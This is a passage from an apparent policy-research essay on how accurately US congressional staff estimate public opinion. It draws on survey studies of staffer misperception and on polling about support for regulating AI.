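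They conclude that the parties are "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology and other characteristics. But much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans is ideological, so controlling for ideology leaves little for party to explain. Majorities in both parties did agree, with a 12-point gap between them.

### Whether staff know what voters want

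The best evidence on whether aides know voters' opinions comes from a 2016 survey reported in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018). The survey covered five subjects, but not AI. The researchers emailed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in every House and Senate office and received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Slightly over half of the respondents worked for Democrats, compared with 43 percent of all senior staffers.

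Each staffer used a slider to estimate what percentage of people in the member's district or state would agree with a policy. The policies were background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide emissions, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law), infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion based on large national surveys with nearly the same wording.

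Staffers' guesses about local opinion were often far off. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the health law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. The estimates of local opinion on carbon limits could themselves be off by up to about 7 points, but 72 percent of the staffers who answered that question missed by more than that.

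Neither a close election nor experience made much difference to how accurately staffers estimated public opinion. Even Republican staffers who expected their member to win by only two points misjudged support for background checks by about 43 points. The staffers' own opinions mattered more. On each subject, those who supported a policy gave higher estimates of public support than those who opposed it, with gaps ranging from 17 points on infrastructure to 36 points on guns.

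Contact with lobbyists may distort these judgements further. In one experiment, staffers were more likely to consider a letter representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if it came from an ordinary person. In another, an estimated 45 percent had developed a new view of a policy after speaking with a group that had donated to their member. That estimate comes from about 100 respondents and is so imprecise that the true share could be close to zero.

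Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, studied a much broader group, including lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, and asked about national opinion instead of opinion in one district. According to a summary by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, people who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten points, and people who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about ten points. The two groups' estimates thus differed by about 20 points, which is within the range that Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in Congress.

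The two studies differ on whether the mistakes lean in one political direction. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that staffers mostly thought their constituents were more conservative than those constituents actually were. *When elites misperceive the public*, Grossmann's interview with Furnas, focuses on people across the political spectrum who assume that the public agrees with them.

For AI, this difference leads to opposite predictions about Democratic aides, nearly all of whom want the government to regulate AI. They will overestimate public support for regulation if they assume that voters agree with them, but underestimate it if they share the general tendency to overestimate how conservative voters are. Either pattern would lead Republican aides who prefer that industry regulate AI to underestimate public support for government regulation.

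No later study seems to have asked congressional staff to estimate public opinion on AI. The closest research on legislators, Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*, uses a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states to examine how AI policy becomes partisan.

Comparing staff answers with voters' opinions on AI requires polling figures for individual districts, and few exist. In January 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts (*New Polling*). That is about 283 people per district, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points before weighting. Staff errors as large as those on background checks would be easy to detect, but ten districts have too few senior aides to represent Congress as a whole.

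Aides and voters would also have to answer identically worded questions. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording. An aide who guessed that 60 percent of voters supported it could be 1 point too high for one version and 18 points too low for another.

An aide may also know that most voters want more regulation of AI but doubt that the issue will affect their votes. Navigator Research found that AI ranked below subjects such as inflation and the economy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. An aide in either party could reasonably conclude from these figures that voters care about AI but have not yet decided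 which party to reward for dealing with it.
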